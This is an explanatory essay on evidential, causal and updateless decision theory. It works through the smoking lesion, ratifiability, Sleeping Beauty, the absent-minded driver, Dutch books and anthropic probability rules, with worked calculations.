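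Critics have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that deliberating need not remove the correlation. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that, on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, the defence works for some deliberative processes. His approach may still give no settled answer in unstable problems, where leaning towards one act makes another look better.

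Isaacs and Levinstein explain that Eells thought the defence also applied to Newcomb's problem. If the prediction and the choice both result from the agent's beliefs and desires, an agent that knows its beliefs and desires learns nothing about the box from its choice, so it takes both boxes. The defence therefore corrects EDT's choice about smoking but loses it the million in Newcomb's problem. The same self-knowledge could also stop an agent from seeing its choice as evidence about its copy's choice, which would undermine cooperation with copies, one of the main attractions of updateless EDT.

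### Choices that survive being made

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the modern form of EDT, proposed a different remedy called ratifiability. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Jeffrey introduced it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. The book's system was meant to handle correlated acts and states without using causal concepts.

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent knows it has made that choice. To test a choice, the agent supposes it has decided on one act, then compares going through with it to switching at the last moment. In the smoking example, if the agent has decided to abstain, the probability of the lesion is 20%. Abstaining is then worth −20,000 and smoking is worth −19,000, so abstaining is not ratifiable. If the agent has decided to smoke, the probability is 80%. Smoking is then worth −79,000 and abstaining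 is worth −80,000, so smoking is ratifiable.

The test relies on a gap between deciding and acting, which lets the agent suppose that it decides one thing and does another. The test also rules out one-boxing, because an agent that has decided to take one box thinks the box is almost certainly full and would get $1,000 more by taking both.

Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of ratifiability because it sometimes rules out every act. For example, suppose a reliable predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent to leave behind. Whichever box the agent decides to take, the other looks better. The agent may be able to avoid this problem by tossing a coin, if the predictor can't foresee how it lands.

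### Who smokes if everyone follows the theory?

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski argues that the standard smoking lesion problem is inconsistent. In the problem, people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. But if everyone follows EDT and believes the statistics, nobody smokes except by accident. Unless the lesion also causes these accidents, smoking is then not evidence of the lesion, and an agent following EDT should smoke. The statistics are also wrong if everyone follows CDT and smokes, which is why Demski later described the problem as uncalibrated for CDT.

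The toxoplasmosis example has a similar weakness. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agent follows a fixed policy while its model of the world treats its actions as uncertain, so the model will eventually fail to match reality. If the statistics come from people who follow neither theory, as a defender of the example could say, the agent has to decide whether those statistics apply to it.

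Demski tries to give the strongest version of the opposing argument (a "steelman") by describing agents for which the correlation would last. A factory has built equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10. The others value it at −1, because they have to buy something to smoke. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

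No robot knows which kind it is. One part of its program calculates expected utilities using the robot's utility function, and another part holds its beliefs but has no access to that function or the calculation. This rules out the tickle defence, because a smoke-lover counts smoking as worth 10 when it calculates but can learn that it loves smoking only from what it does.

The robots follow EDT and explore with a small probability ε. If every smoke-lover smoked, smoking would be an almost certain sign of destruction. Smoke-lovers would value smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so they would stop. If they smoked only when exploring, smoking would not be evidence of destruction, and they would start. The stable smoking rate is in between, where smoking and abstaining look equally good to them.

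A commenter on Demski's post worked out where this point lies. With equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke with probability 1.5ε and the others with probability ε, so 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers. A smoke-lover values smoking at 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50. Almost no robots smoke, so about 50% of those that abstain are smoke-lovers, and abstaining is also worth 0.5 × (−100) = −50.

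If ε is 1%, a smoke-lover smokes only 1.5% of the time, even though it would be 10 better off smoking and the hunter comes for it either way. A smoke-lover following CDT values smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes.

Demski says that being updateless doesn't help, because there is no more ignorant position from which a robot could usefully choose. He takes an updateless agent to be one that uses a decision theory to choose its policy as soon as it exists. But by then the robot already is or isn't a smoke-lover, and it evaluates policies with the corresponding utility function. Its policy is therefore evidence about whether it loves smoke, and so about whether the hunter will destroy it.

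A reader suggested letting a policy consult the robot's true utility function. Both kinds of robot might then turn themselves into CDT agents. Demski replied that the robots that don't love smoking would refuse. They don't know that they don't love it, so they would expect that a successor with access to their true utility function might smoke. They could instead write out their own utility function for the successor, but that would reveal which kind they are.

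### Turning ignorance against CDT

Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, though he thinks they are a fair model of one part of people's ignorance about their own values. Another commenter showed that this kind of ignorance can also make CDT do badly. In this version, robots don't care whether they live or die. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy, then terribly sick if it survives, so it values smoking at 10 if the hunter destroys it and −90 if not. The other robots value smoking at −100 in either case, and all robots value abstaining at 0.

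A smoke-lover following CDT thinks it has a 50% chance of being destroyed, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover. It concludes that the hunter will destroy it and that smoking is worth 10, so it smokes. This is the right choice because every smoke-lover is in fact destroyed.

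The commenter thinks the problem in both examples comes from how the robots calculate. A smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it isn't one, but still uses a smoke-lover's utilities for that case. If it used the other kind's utilities there, all robots would make the same calculation, and you couldn't tell the kinds apart by their choices. In Demski's original example, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that dislike it.

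Another reply defends CDT by replacing the cigarette with a magic sword, which brings good people glory and gives evil people a permanent itch. People don't know whether they are good, so if half the population is evil, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone. Someone who noticed a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it could infer that she was good, but she would be using evidence that the robots don't have.

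The reply explains why CDT's choice is reasonable given the evidence it uses. But good people who follow EDT still end up better off, because they learn something true from the fact that only good people would pick up the sword. CDT gets better results in Demski's example, and EDT gets better results in the commenter's.

Demski called the commenter's version of the robots an excellent example and tried to combine the two theories. For each act, the agent would condition on taking it, then intervene to switch to the other act, and compare the results. Like ratifiability, which Demski mentions as a similar idea, this method lets an act serve as evidence but holds that evidence fixed when comparing the act with its alternatives. Demski claimed that the method solved both problems, but withdrew the claim after the commenter checked the numbers.

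Demski says that people working on these problems commonly prefer some kind of updateless CDT, but that nobody has adequately established that it is better than updateless EDT. The traditional arguments for CDT don't settle the question, because the classic smoking lesion problem is inconsistent and updateless EDT already refuses the blackmailer. His robot example provides a new argument, but he notes that it may depend on the details of the robots' ignorance about themselves.

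### Knowing one's own strategy

In a separate argument, Demski gives conditions under which EDT and CDT always agree. His agents choose a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. He assumes that:

- the agent gives more than a minimum probability ε only to actions with the highest expected utility;
- every action has a probability of at least ε, so that the agent explores;
- when the agent evaluates its actions, it already knows which mixed strategy it will use;
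- nothing except the mixed strategy directly influences which action comes out.

Suppose the lesion tends to give agents a strategy of smoking 90% of the time, while agents without it tend to smoke 10% of the time. An agent that knows it has the 90% strategy has already learned that it probably has the lesion. Whether it smokes on a given occasion depends only on a random draw unrelated to the lesion, so the agent gives the lesion the same probability whether it conditions on smoking or on abstaining. Conditioning on an action and intervening on it therefore give the same expected utility, and the same mixed strategies are acceptable under both theories.

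The most important assumption is that the agent knows its strategy. Exploration only keeps the conditional expectations defined, and Demski gives an approximate version of the argument without it. The last assumption also matters, because a lesion that biased the random draw would make the action informative again. But even if the draw is fair, an agent that doesn't know its strategy can learn about it from its action, and so learn about the lesion. The smoking robots are in this position because they don't know which kind they are.

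Some people who like EDT won't welcome this agreement. Whether it follows EDT or CDT, an agent that knows its strategy takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is imperfect, and it defects against its copy. Demski concluded that these problems called for tools like updateless reasoning, and that a better notion of counterfactuals wouldn't solve them.

The argument doesn't apply to updateless EDT, which compares policies rather than the actions that a known policy produces. Demski points out that the argument would fail if the agent compared mixed strategies, since EDT and CDT can give the same strategy different values. An agent that is certain of its strategy also can't condition on having a different one, because it gives that possibility probability zero, as in the five-and-ten problem.

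Demski later became much less optimistic about the general lesson after a discussion with Benja Fallenstein, because his framework can't represent XOR blackmail. An EDT agent that experimented after receiving letters would find that its house had termites exactly when it refused to pay, even though it seems obvious that paying has no effect on termites. Demski didn't know where our sense of causation in this case comes from, or whether to trust it.

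### Causation as a pattern in one's beliefs

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has argued that an evidential agent does not need a separate concept of causation, because all that matters about causation for making decisions is which variables a causal graph implies are independent given others. For example, if A causes B, B causes C, and there are no other links between them, then A and C are independent given B.

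Suppose an agent is choosing X, cares about Y, and conditions on everything that directly influences its choice. Any link between X and Y that doesn't run through the effects of X has to pass through one of these influences, so once the agent knows them, it learns nothing about Y from X except what X brings about. Conditioning on X then gives the same answer as intervening on it. Christiano regards causal decision theory as a useful shortcut because it lets the agent ignore the complicated causes of its own decision.

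A proposed counterexample from the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* shows why the inputs matter. An agent can attempt a mission that gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails. The chance of success seems to be 50%, but a calculation that reduces the payoff by 10 would revise it to 1% or 99%. The commenter argued that an EDT agent would skip the calculation, because if such agents normally calculate, an agent that attempts the mission should infer that the answer was 99%. The attempt would then be worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89.

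Demski replied that the agent also knows it hasn't done the calculation. Given that, attempting the mission has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, so the agent does the calculation first. The commenter then accepted that the example required a very badly designed agent.

Christiano's account also covers logical links, such as the one between two distant calculators working out the same sum. Even if we knew every physical fact about how they were built, one display would still be evidence about the other until we worked out the sum ourselves. We can represent this link by adding the correct answer to the graph as a common cause of both displays. An agent playing against its copy can likewise treat the output of their shared code as a common cause of both their choices, and so cooperate. The "CDT" that agrees with EDT on this account is therefore closer to FDT than to standard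 CDT.

Critics object that the word "inputs" tacitly assumes causal knowledge. A and C are independent given B if A causes B and B causes C, but also if C causes B and B causes A. Conditional independence therefore can't show which variables cause the decision. That information has to come from elsewhere, and the critics say that an agent that uses it no longer follows EDT.

Defenders reply that any agent needs access to its inputs to decide, so it doesn't have to discover that they come before its decision. Including the decision in the graph also helps to tell other causal structures apart. For example, if the decision affects A, then C depends on the decision when A causes B and B causes C, but not when C causes B and B causes A.

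The reply works for inputs that the agent can see. An agent can't condition on the value of an input it can't see, such as the robots' utility functions. To behave sensibly, it would have to know that the input is a cause of its decision and ignore any correlation that passes through that input. Intervening does this, and it requires causal knowledge that the agent doesn't get from its inputs alone.

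An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is caused mainly by its own code. Suppose the agent's prior includes the code, but it hasn't yet worked out which policy the code produces. A lesion that influences the policy must act through the code, which the agent already knows. The policy therefore gives it no further evidence about the lesion, but is still evidence of what a copy running the same code will do. Such an updateless EDT agent would smoke in the smoking lesion problem and also cooperate with its copy.

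The same problem would arise here only if an unknown logical fact influenced both the agent's policy and something the agent shouldn't try to control. *Is EDT correct?* asks for an example and describes a failed attempt to build one. In that attempt, a law of physics affects both whether an agent chews gum and how many planets there are. The unknown fact is how common this law is among the worlds in the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs can generate. The lack of a good example is encouraging for updateless EDT, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

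### Paying to weaken bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein give a case against EDT with no lesion and no predictor. Captors privately toss a fair coin and will torture a prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before they act on the result, John goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that the light is red in any later round, however the coin landed. The captors then erase his memory of his decision. He is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

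John sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. If he is someone who refuses to pay, he hasn't paid to make the light red, and the probability of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and he may have paid to make the light red. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, and the probability of torture is 86.7%. An agent following EDT therefore pays if it cares enough about avoiding torture.

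Paying achieves nothing, since people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would also pay to avoid seeing what is in the box, but that payment stops it from later taking both boxes, which it now expects to be a mistake. John's payment doesn't prevent any later mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

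The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one disputed view, all he learns from seeing red is that he sees red at least once, so the probability of torture is the same whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by using a second coin flip to determine which round's light is bright and which is dim, so that no two flashes look the same. The 86.7% figure comes from this version.

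The tickle defence doesn't help here, because paying itself makes the light less informative, whether or not John knows his motives. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that requiring ratifiability would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they reject that requirement and direct their argument at EDT in its usual form.

An updateless EDT agent, which chooses its policy by the prior, refuses to pay in this case. Before any light flashes, the probability of torture is 50% whether John's policy is to pay or to refuse. If his policy is to pay, there is a 50% chance that the first light is red, in which case he pays in both rounds, and a 9% chance that only the second light is red, in which case he pays once. Paying therefore costs $1.09 on average and leaves the risk of torture unchanged.

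Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar case in which even ordinary EDT gives this answer. A company warns people a day before they get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends them false alarms at random. Someone following EDT wouldn't pay the fee, because it doesn't change the risk of a migraine. But if she received a warning, she would be glad to learn she had paid it.

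## Can an agent that updates on its evidence reach the same verdicts?

The prisoner who pays to weaken bad news doesn't know which round he is in. Philosophers use the term "self-locating belief" for a belief about one's own place in the world, such as what day it is or which round this is. An updateless agent can choose without such beliefs because it compares whole policies from a standpoint before the problem begins. An agent that updates has to rely on them, and in some problems the right self-locating beliefs lead it to the updateless verdict.

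The usual example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated this many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

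Each answer comes from a general rule. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a possible world w, and let n(w) be the number of moments in w at which the agent sees exactly what it sees now.

- **Self-sampling assumption (SSA):** rule out any world where n(w) is zero, keep the relative weights of the others, and divide each world's weight equally among its n(w) moments.
- **Self-indication assumption (SIA):** give each of these moments the full weight P(w) of its world, then rescale so that the total is 1. A world with twice as many such moments counts twice as much.

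Under SSA, Beauty assigns probability 1/2 to the coin having landed heads and today being Monday, and 1/4 each to tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday. Under SIA, she assigns 1/3 to each of these three possibilities.

SSA has other versions because the rule depends on a "reference class", the set of observers or moments with which the agent compares itself. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, distinguishes the narrow version above from one whose reference class contains every moment of every observer. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, the narrow version leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, because she wakes on Monday however the coin lands. The probability rises to 2/3 if her reference class contains all her wakings. From here on, "SSA" means the narrow version.

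### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a problem that shows how these rules interact with decision theory. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry discussed it in the same journal issue. A driver will come to a junction and, if he doesn't exit there, to a second one that looks the same. At the second, he won't remember the first. Exiting at the first junction is worth 0, at the second 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

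The driver can leave his choice to chance. His policy is therefore a single number, the probability x that he continues whenever he comes to a junction. He gets 4 with probability x(1 − x) and 1 with probability x², so the policy's expected utility under the prior is

4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x².

This is highest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Without randomising, he could get at most 1.

Suppose he has adopted this policy, follows CDT, and finds himself at a junction. He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so under SIA his credence is 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. He compares exiting now with continuing now, assuming he would keep to his policy at the other junction. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 from the first junction and 1 from the second, so its expected value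 is also 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to depart from his policy.

For a driver with policy x, the expected payoff from continuing minus that from exiting is (4 − 6x)/(1 + x). This is positive when x is below 2/3 and negative when it is above, so 2/3 is the only stable choice. The numerator, 4 − 6x, is the slope of the policy's expected payoff, 4x − 3x². Under SIA, the causal driver's comparison is therefore proportional to what he would gain by raising x slightly.

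An evidential driver instead supposes that he continues with the same probability x at both junctions. Under SSA, he keeps his prior probability for each kind of trip when he sees a junction, because every trip includes one. He therefore maximises 4x − 3x² and also chooses 2/3.

If he uses SIA, trips that reach the second junction count double because they contain two moments. His expected utility is then

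[2 × 4x(1 − x) + 2 × x²] / [(1 − x) + 2x] = 2(4x − 3x²)/(1 + x),

which is highest at about x = 0.53. Trips that end at the first junction pay nothing, but SIA gives them only half the weight of the others, so he underrates the danger of exiting too soon. He thinks his policy is worth 1.67 and that 2/3 would be worth 1.60. Over many trips he averages about 1.28, when he could have had 1.33.

| Decision theory | Self-locating rule | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
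|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | SIA | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT | SSA | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT | SSA | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT | SIA | 0.53 | 1.28 |

### Counting the same correlation twice

A causal driver thinks about one junction at a time, so without SIA he would ignore that his policy operates twice on some trips. SIA corrects for this by giving those trips extra weight. An evidential driver already accounts for it by supposing that he does the same at both junctions, so if he also uses SIA, he counts the second junction twice.

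The same mistake can cost Beauty money whichever way the coin lands. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers, which Conitzer (2015) recounts in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each waking, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. Both bets are fair by a causal halfer's probabilities, and a slight change to the payoffs would make her want them. If she takes every bet, she pays 25 and gets back 20 if the coin lands heads, or pays 35 and gets back 30 if it lands tails, since she then wakes twice.

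An evidential halfer refuses the second bet. She expects to make the same choice at every waking, so accepting would win her 10 on heads and lose her 20 on tails. A causal thirder also refuses, since she thinks she has a 1/3 chance of winning 10 and a 2/3 chance of losing 10. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that both combinations are safe from Dutch books in a range of such problems.

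Briggs also gave bets that exploit an evidential thirder. In one version, the Sunday bet wins 17 on heads and loses 14 on tails, and the bet at each waking loses 19 on heads and wins 6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth 1.5 on average, so she accepts it. When she wakes, she expects to take the waking bet twice if the coin landed tails, so she values it at 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19 = 1.67 and accepts it too. She loses 2 overall whether the coin lands heads or tails.

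Double counting can happen even when every world has the same number of observers. DiGiovanni discusses an example of Paul Christiano's in which an agent gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50%, then checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator returns "true". Somebody then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, taking the bet has an expected loss of about $9.

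Suppose, though, that the universe is so large that N copies of the agent face this choice, each with its own calculator, and that the agent cares equally about what every copy wins. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and win $1 each. If it is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and lose $1,000 each. An evidential agent that has updated to 99% values the bet at

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 = $0.88N,

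so it accepts. It has used the calculator's reliability once to form its belief and again to count the copies that will bet. With the prior probability of 50%, the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × 1,000, a loss of about $4.51N, and the agent refuses.

SSA gives the same answer as the prior here, because some copies see "true" whether or not the statement is true. So the agent still gives the statement a probability of 50% after reading the calculator, but bets as if it were 99% sure. Many people will find this mismatch as strange as the bad bet.

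An agent that can copy itself could do even worse by combining EDT with SIA. Suppose it can pay $10 for a 1% chance of $100, and can arrange for 1,000 copies of itself to wake up if it wins, each believing it is about to make this decision. Under this plan, there are 1,001 moments like the present one if the agent wins and one if it loses, so the probability of winning under SIA is 10.01/(10.01 + 0.99) = 91%. The agent therefore values the plan at $91 and pays $10 for a ticket with an expected value of $1.

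### A Dutch book that catches both kinds of evidentialist

SSA doesn't always protect an evidential agent. Conitzer imagines an experiment in which Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday has no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Her average gain is 1, so she accepts. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if that coin landed "opposite". She accepts this bet every time, and so loses 2 overall however the coin lands. If it landed "grey", she gets the second offer once, so she pays 44 in total and gets back 42. If it landed "opposite", she gets the second offer twice, so she pays 68 in total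 and gets back 66.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three equally likely situations fit what she sees: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halfers and thirders should agree about this, because each remaining world contains exactly one white room. The probability of "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A causal Beauty expects 2/3 × 33 = 22 back from a bet that costs 24, so she refuses it.

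An evidential Beauty notices that she would face the same problem in the black room, with the colours reversed. If she accepts now, that is good evidence that she accepts there too. She therefore expects to win 18 over the two days if the coin landed "opposite" and lose 24 if it landed "grey". Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts.

In the white room, Beauty has ruled out the world in which Monday's room was black and Tuesday's is grey. Conitzer points out that this is the only world where accepting in a black room loses money. Her evidence about what she does in black rooms therefore makes the bet look better than it is. Under the prior, a policy of accepting in both rooms gains 18 half the time and loses 24 half the time, for an average loss of 3, so an updateless EDT agent refuses.

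This also explains why EDT with SSA worked for the driver, since seeing a junction ruled out no trips. More generally, updating under SSA does no harm when the agent's choice makes no difference in the discarded worlds. But here the choice in the white room is evidence about the choice in the black one, so it matters in a world that Beauty has discarded.

DiGiovanni argues that neither sure loss shows that an evidential agent has made a mistake. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bet, because she has nothing to update on yet. If she can't, the later bet is worth taking by her updated beliefs when she wakes, whatever she bought on Sunday. He argues that she shouldn't choose as though she were still in her earlier position. This resembles the compatibilist's answer to Omega, and anyone who thinks an act is justified by the policy it belongs to can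 give the same reply to both. His answer also means accepting that an evidential agent that updates won't always follow the best policy unless it commits in advance.

### Every best policy is stable

The agreement between CDT with SIA and the best policy in the driver's problem is an instance of a general result. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, considers an agent that moves through a series of states. At each state it receives an observation and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent remembers nothing, so its action can depend only on its current observation. "Cartesian" means that the agent affects the world only through its actions. The driver's problem fits this description, and so does Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

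Taylor proves that if a policy has the highest expected utility under the prior, then every action it might take after an observation is best by CDT's standard. The agent must use SIA to work out which state it is in, and must assume that it keeps to the policy elsewhere. The proof considers a small change to the policy:

1. Suppose that, after observation o, the policy sometimes takes action a although action b is better by this standard.
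2. Make b slightly more likely after o, and a slightly less likely.
3. For a small enough change, the effect on the policy's expected utility is the sum of its effects at each state where the agent sees o, weighted by how often the agent expects to visit that state.
4. These frequencies are the weights that SIA uses, up to a constant factor. The change therefore increases the policy's expected utility.
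5. So the original policy wasn't the best one.

The converse is false, because CDT with SIA can also endorse a policy that is not the best one. Suppose the driver gets 1 for exiting at the first junction, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for driving past both. He should always continue, which earns 2. But if his policy is always to exit, he is sure that he is at the first junction and that, if he continued, he would exit at the second and get 0. Under CDT with SIA, he therefore exits and gets 1. To reach the better policy, he would have to change what he does at both junctions at once, as in the button experiment that was a problem for UDT 1.0.

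### Being the predictor's simulation

CDT benefits from SIA only if the agent thinks it might be in more than one place. Several writers have suggested that this applies to Newcomb's problem, because an agent facing the boxes might be a simulation the predictor runs to make her prediction. If it is, its choice causes her to fill the real box or leave it empty. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from this idea. If the agent cares about what the real agent receives and gives a credence of 1/2 to being the simulation, the expected gain from taking one box instead of two is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so a causal agent takes one box.

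They also consider a predictor who is only 75% accurate. She could achieve this by tossing a coin: on tails she simulates the agent, and on heads she decides at random whether to fill the box. The agent's situation is then like Beauty's, with one moment after heads and two after tails. SIA gives a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, so one-boxing is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying this by 1.5, the expected number of moments, gives $499,000, exactly the difference between the two policies under the prior. SSA gives a 1/4 chance, which also favours one-boxing here. But if the predictor's accuracy is between about 50.05% and 50.1%, a causal agent using SSA takes both boxes when the best policy is to take one.

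Some predictions and correlations fit this picture less well. Cooper and colleagues describe twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate in each decision with probability F(p). Cooper and colleagues call F a dependence function, and anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy in this way a dependant.

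In one version, F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore imagine six simulations of herself and one real Dorothea. By SIA, she gives 6/7 probability to being a simulation. Her best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and CDT with SIA permits it. But it also permits always defecting, as well as cooperating about 36% of the time, which is her worst policy.

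In another version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. No fixed number of simulations can produce this exactly, because Cooper and colleagues prove that simulations can reproduce only polynomials with no negative coefficients. They therefore propose a rule that doesn't require simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. The agent's credence that it is at state s is

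P(s | π) = ρ(s) × N(s) / Σ ρ(s′) × N(s′),

where N(s) is the expected number of times s occurs under policy π and the sum runs over all states s′ at which somebody acts. The weight ρ(s) reflects how much the dependant acting at s responds to small changes in π. A second function specifies how the agent's choice would alter that dependant's action.

Suppose Dorothea's policy is always to cooperate. Under one acceptable set of weights, her credence is 1/3 that she is herself and 2/3 that she is Theodora at one of her two wakings. If she is herself, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 whenever the drug doesn't interfere with her choice, or by 1.6 on average. If she is Theodora, cooperating makes it 40 percentage points more likely that Theodora cooperates both times, which is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to Dorothea. Overall, cooperating is better by 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 = 0.27, so she keeps to her policy,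 which is also the best one.

Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT with this rule always permits the best policy, provided that two conditions hold:

- **Smooth dependence.** Every dependence function is differentiable, so a small change in the agent's policy never makes a dependant's behaviour jump. A predictor who fills the box only for agents that are certain to take one box would violate this.
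- **Independent actions.** Once the policies are fixed, each action is a separate random draw. Theodora's first choice, for example, tells us nothing more about her second.

They also prove that the approach has a limit when dependence functions can jump. In that case, there is a decision problem whose single best policy CDT doesn't permit under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. Beliefs are reasonable here if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, expects its choice to make that copy more likely to choose the same way, and gives no credence to being in a state that never occurs.

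### When there is no copy in the other branch

The approach can also handle counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent. If the coin lands heads, it appears to the copy that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100. An agent in this situation can't tell whether it is the copy or the real agent, so it gives each a credence of 1/2. The expected value of paying is then $4,950, the same as under the prior, so a causal agent pays even though it updates.

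But Omega might not run a copy. It could read the agent's program and prove that it pays, or generalise from how the agent has behaved before. Then nobody in the heads branch sees a coin that landed tails. An agent that sees tails can therefore rule out the heads branch under either SSA or SIA, so it has no self-locating uncertainty to weigh. Both EDT and CDT then refuse to pay, as in Nesov's original story. The updateless agent pays whether or not Omega runs a copy, because the value of the policy depends on how accurate Omega's predictions are, not on how Omega makes them.

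Differences between copies can cause the same trouble. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear different-coloured shoes. Each can see that she isn't the other, so ordinary self-locating beliefs give a causal agent no reason to cooperate, however similarly the twins reason. Their general rule therefore lets an agent give credence to being something that doesn't share its observations. In counterfactual mugging, an agent following this rule could identify with Omega's prediction, even though Omega ran no copy, and would then pay. But it would have to see that the coin landed tails and still think it might be a calculation made after heads, so it is hard to see in what sense it has updated on the coin.

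### Dropping self-locating probability

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes the simpler approach of not using these probabilities at all. He argues that the usual foundations for probability don't settle which ones Beauty should have. Heads comes up in half of all experiments but in only a third of all wakings, and long-run frequency gives no basis for choosing which to count. Dutch books don't settle the matter either, because whether a set of bets hurts Beauty depends on how much she cares, at each waking, about what she wins at the others.

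His anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, Beauty's preferences, and how her decision at one waking is linked to her decisions at the others. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total over all her wakings, buying at price c is worth 0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × 2(1 − c), so she should pay up to about 67 cents, like someone who thinks tails has a probability of 2/3. If she cares about the average per waking, buying is worth 0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × (1 − c), so she should pay up to 50 cents. She gives tails an ordinary probability of 1/2 in both cases, and only her preferences differ.

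Armstrong extends this to agents that aren't identical by using what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that become true when the agents hold them. For example, two agents who each promise to buy a ticket if the other does can each correctly expect the other to match its choice. He describes his theory as the version of UDT and FDT for problems about self-location. In the driver's case, this means maximising 4x − 3x². He claims only that agents who follow the theory can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of rationality.

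### What can matching verdicts settle?

EDT with SSA and CDT with SIA generally recommend the same actions, so Armstrong concludes that we can't tell from Beauty's behaviour which decision theory she follows or which probabilities she holds. A Dutch book has the same limitation because it tests a decision theory and a self-locating rule together. A thirder can attribute Hitchcock's Dutch book to the halfer's probabilities, while *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfers, attributes it to CDT.

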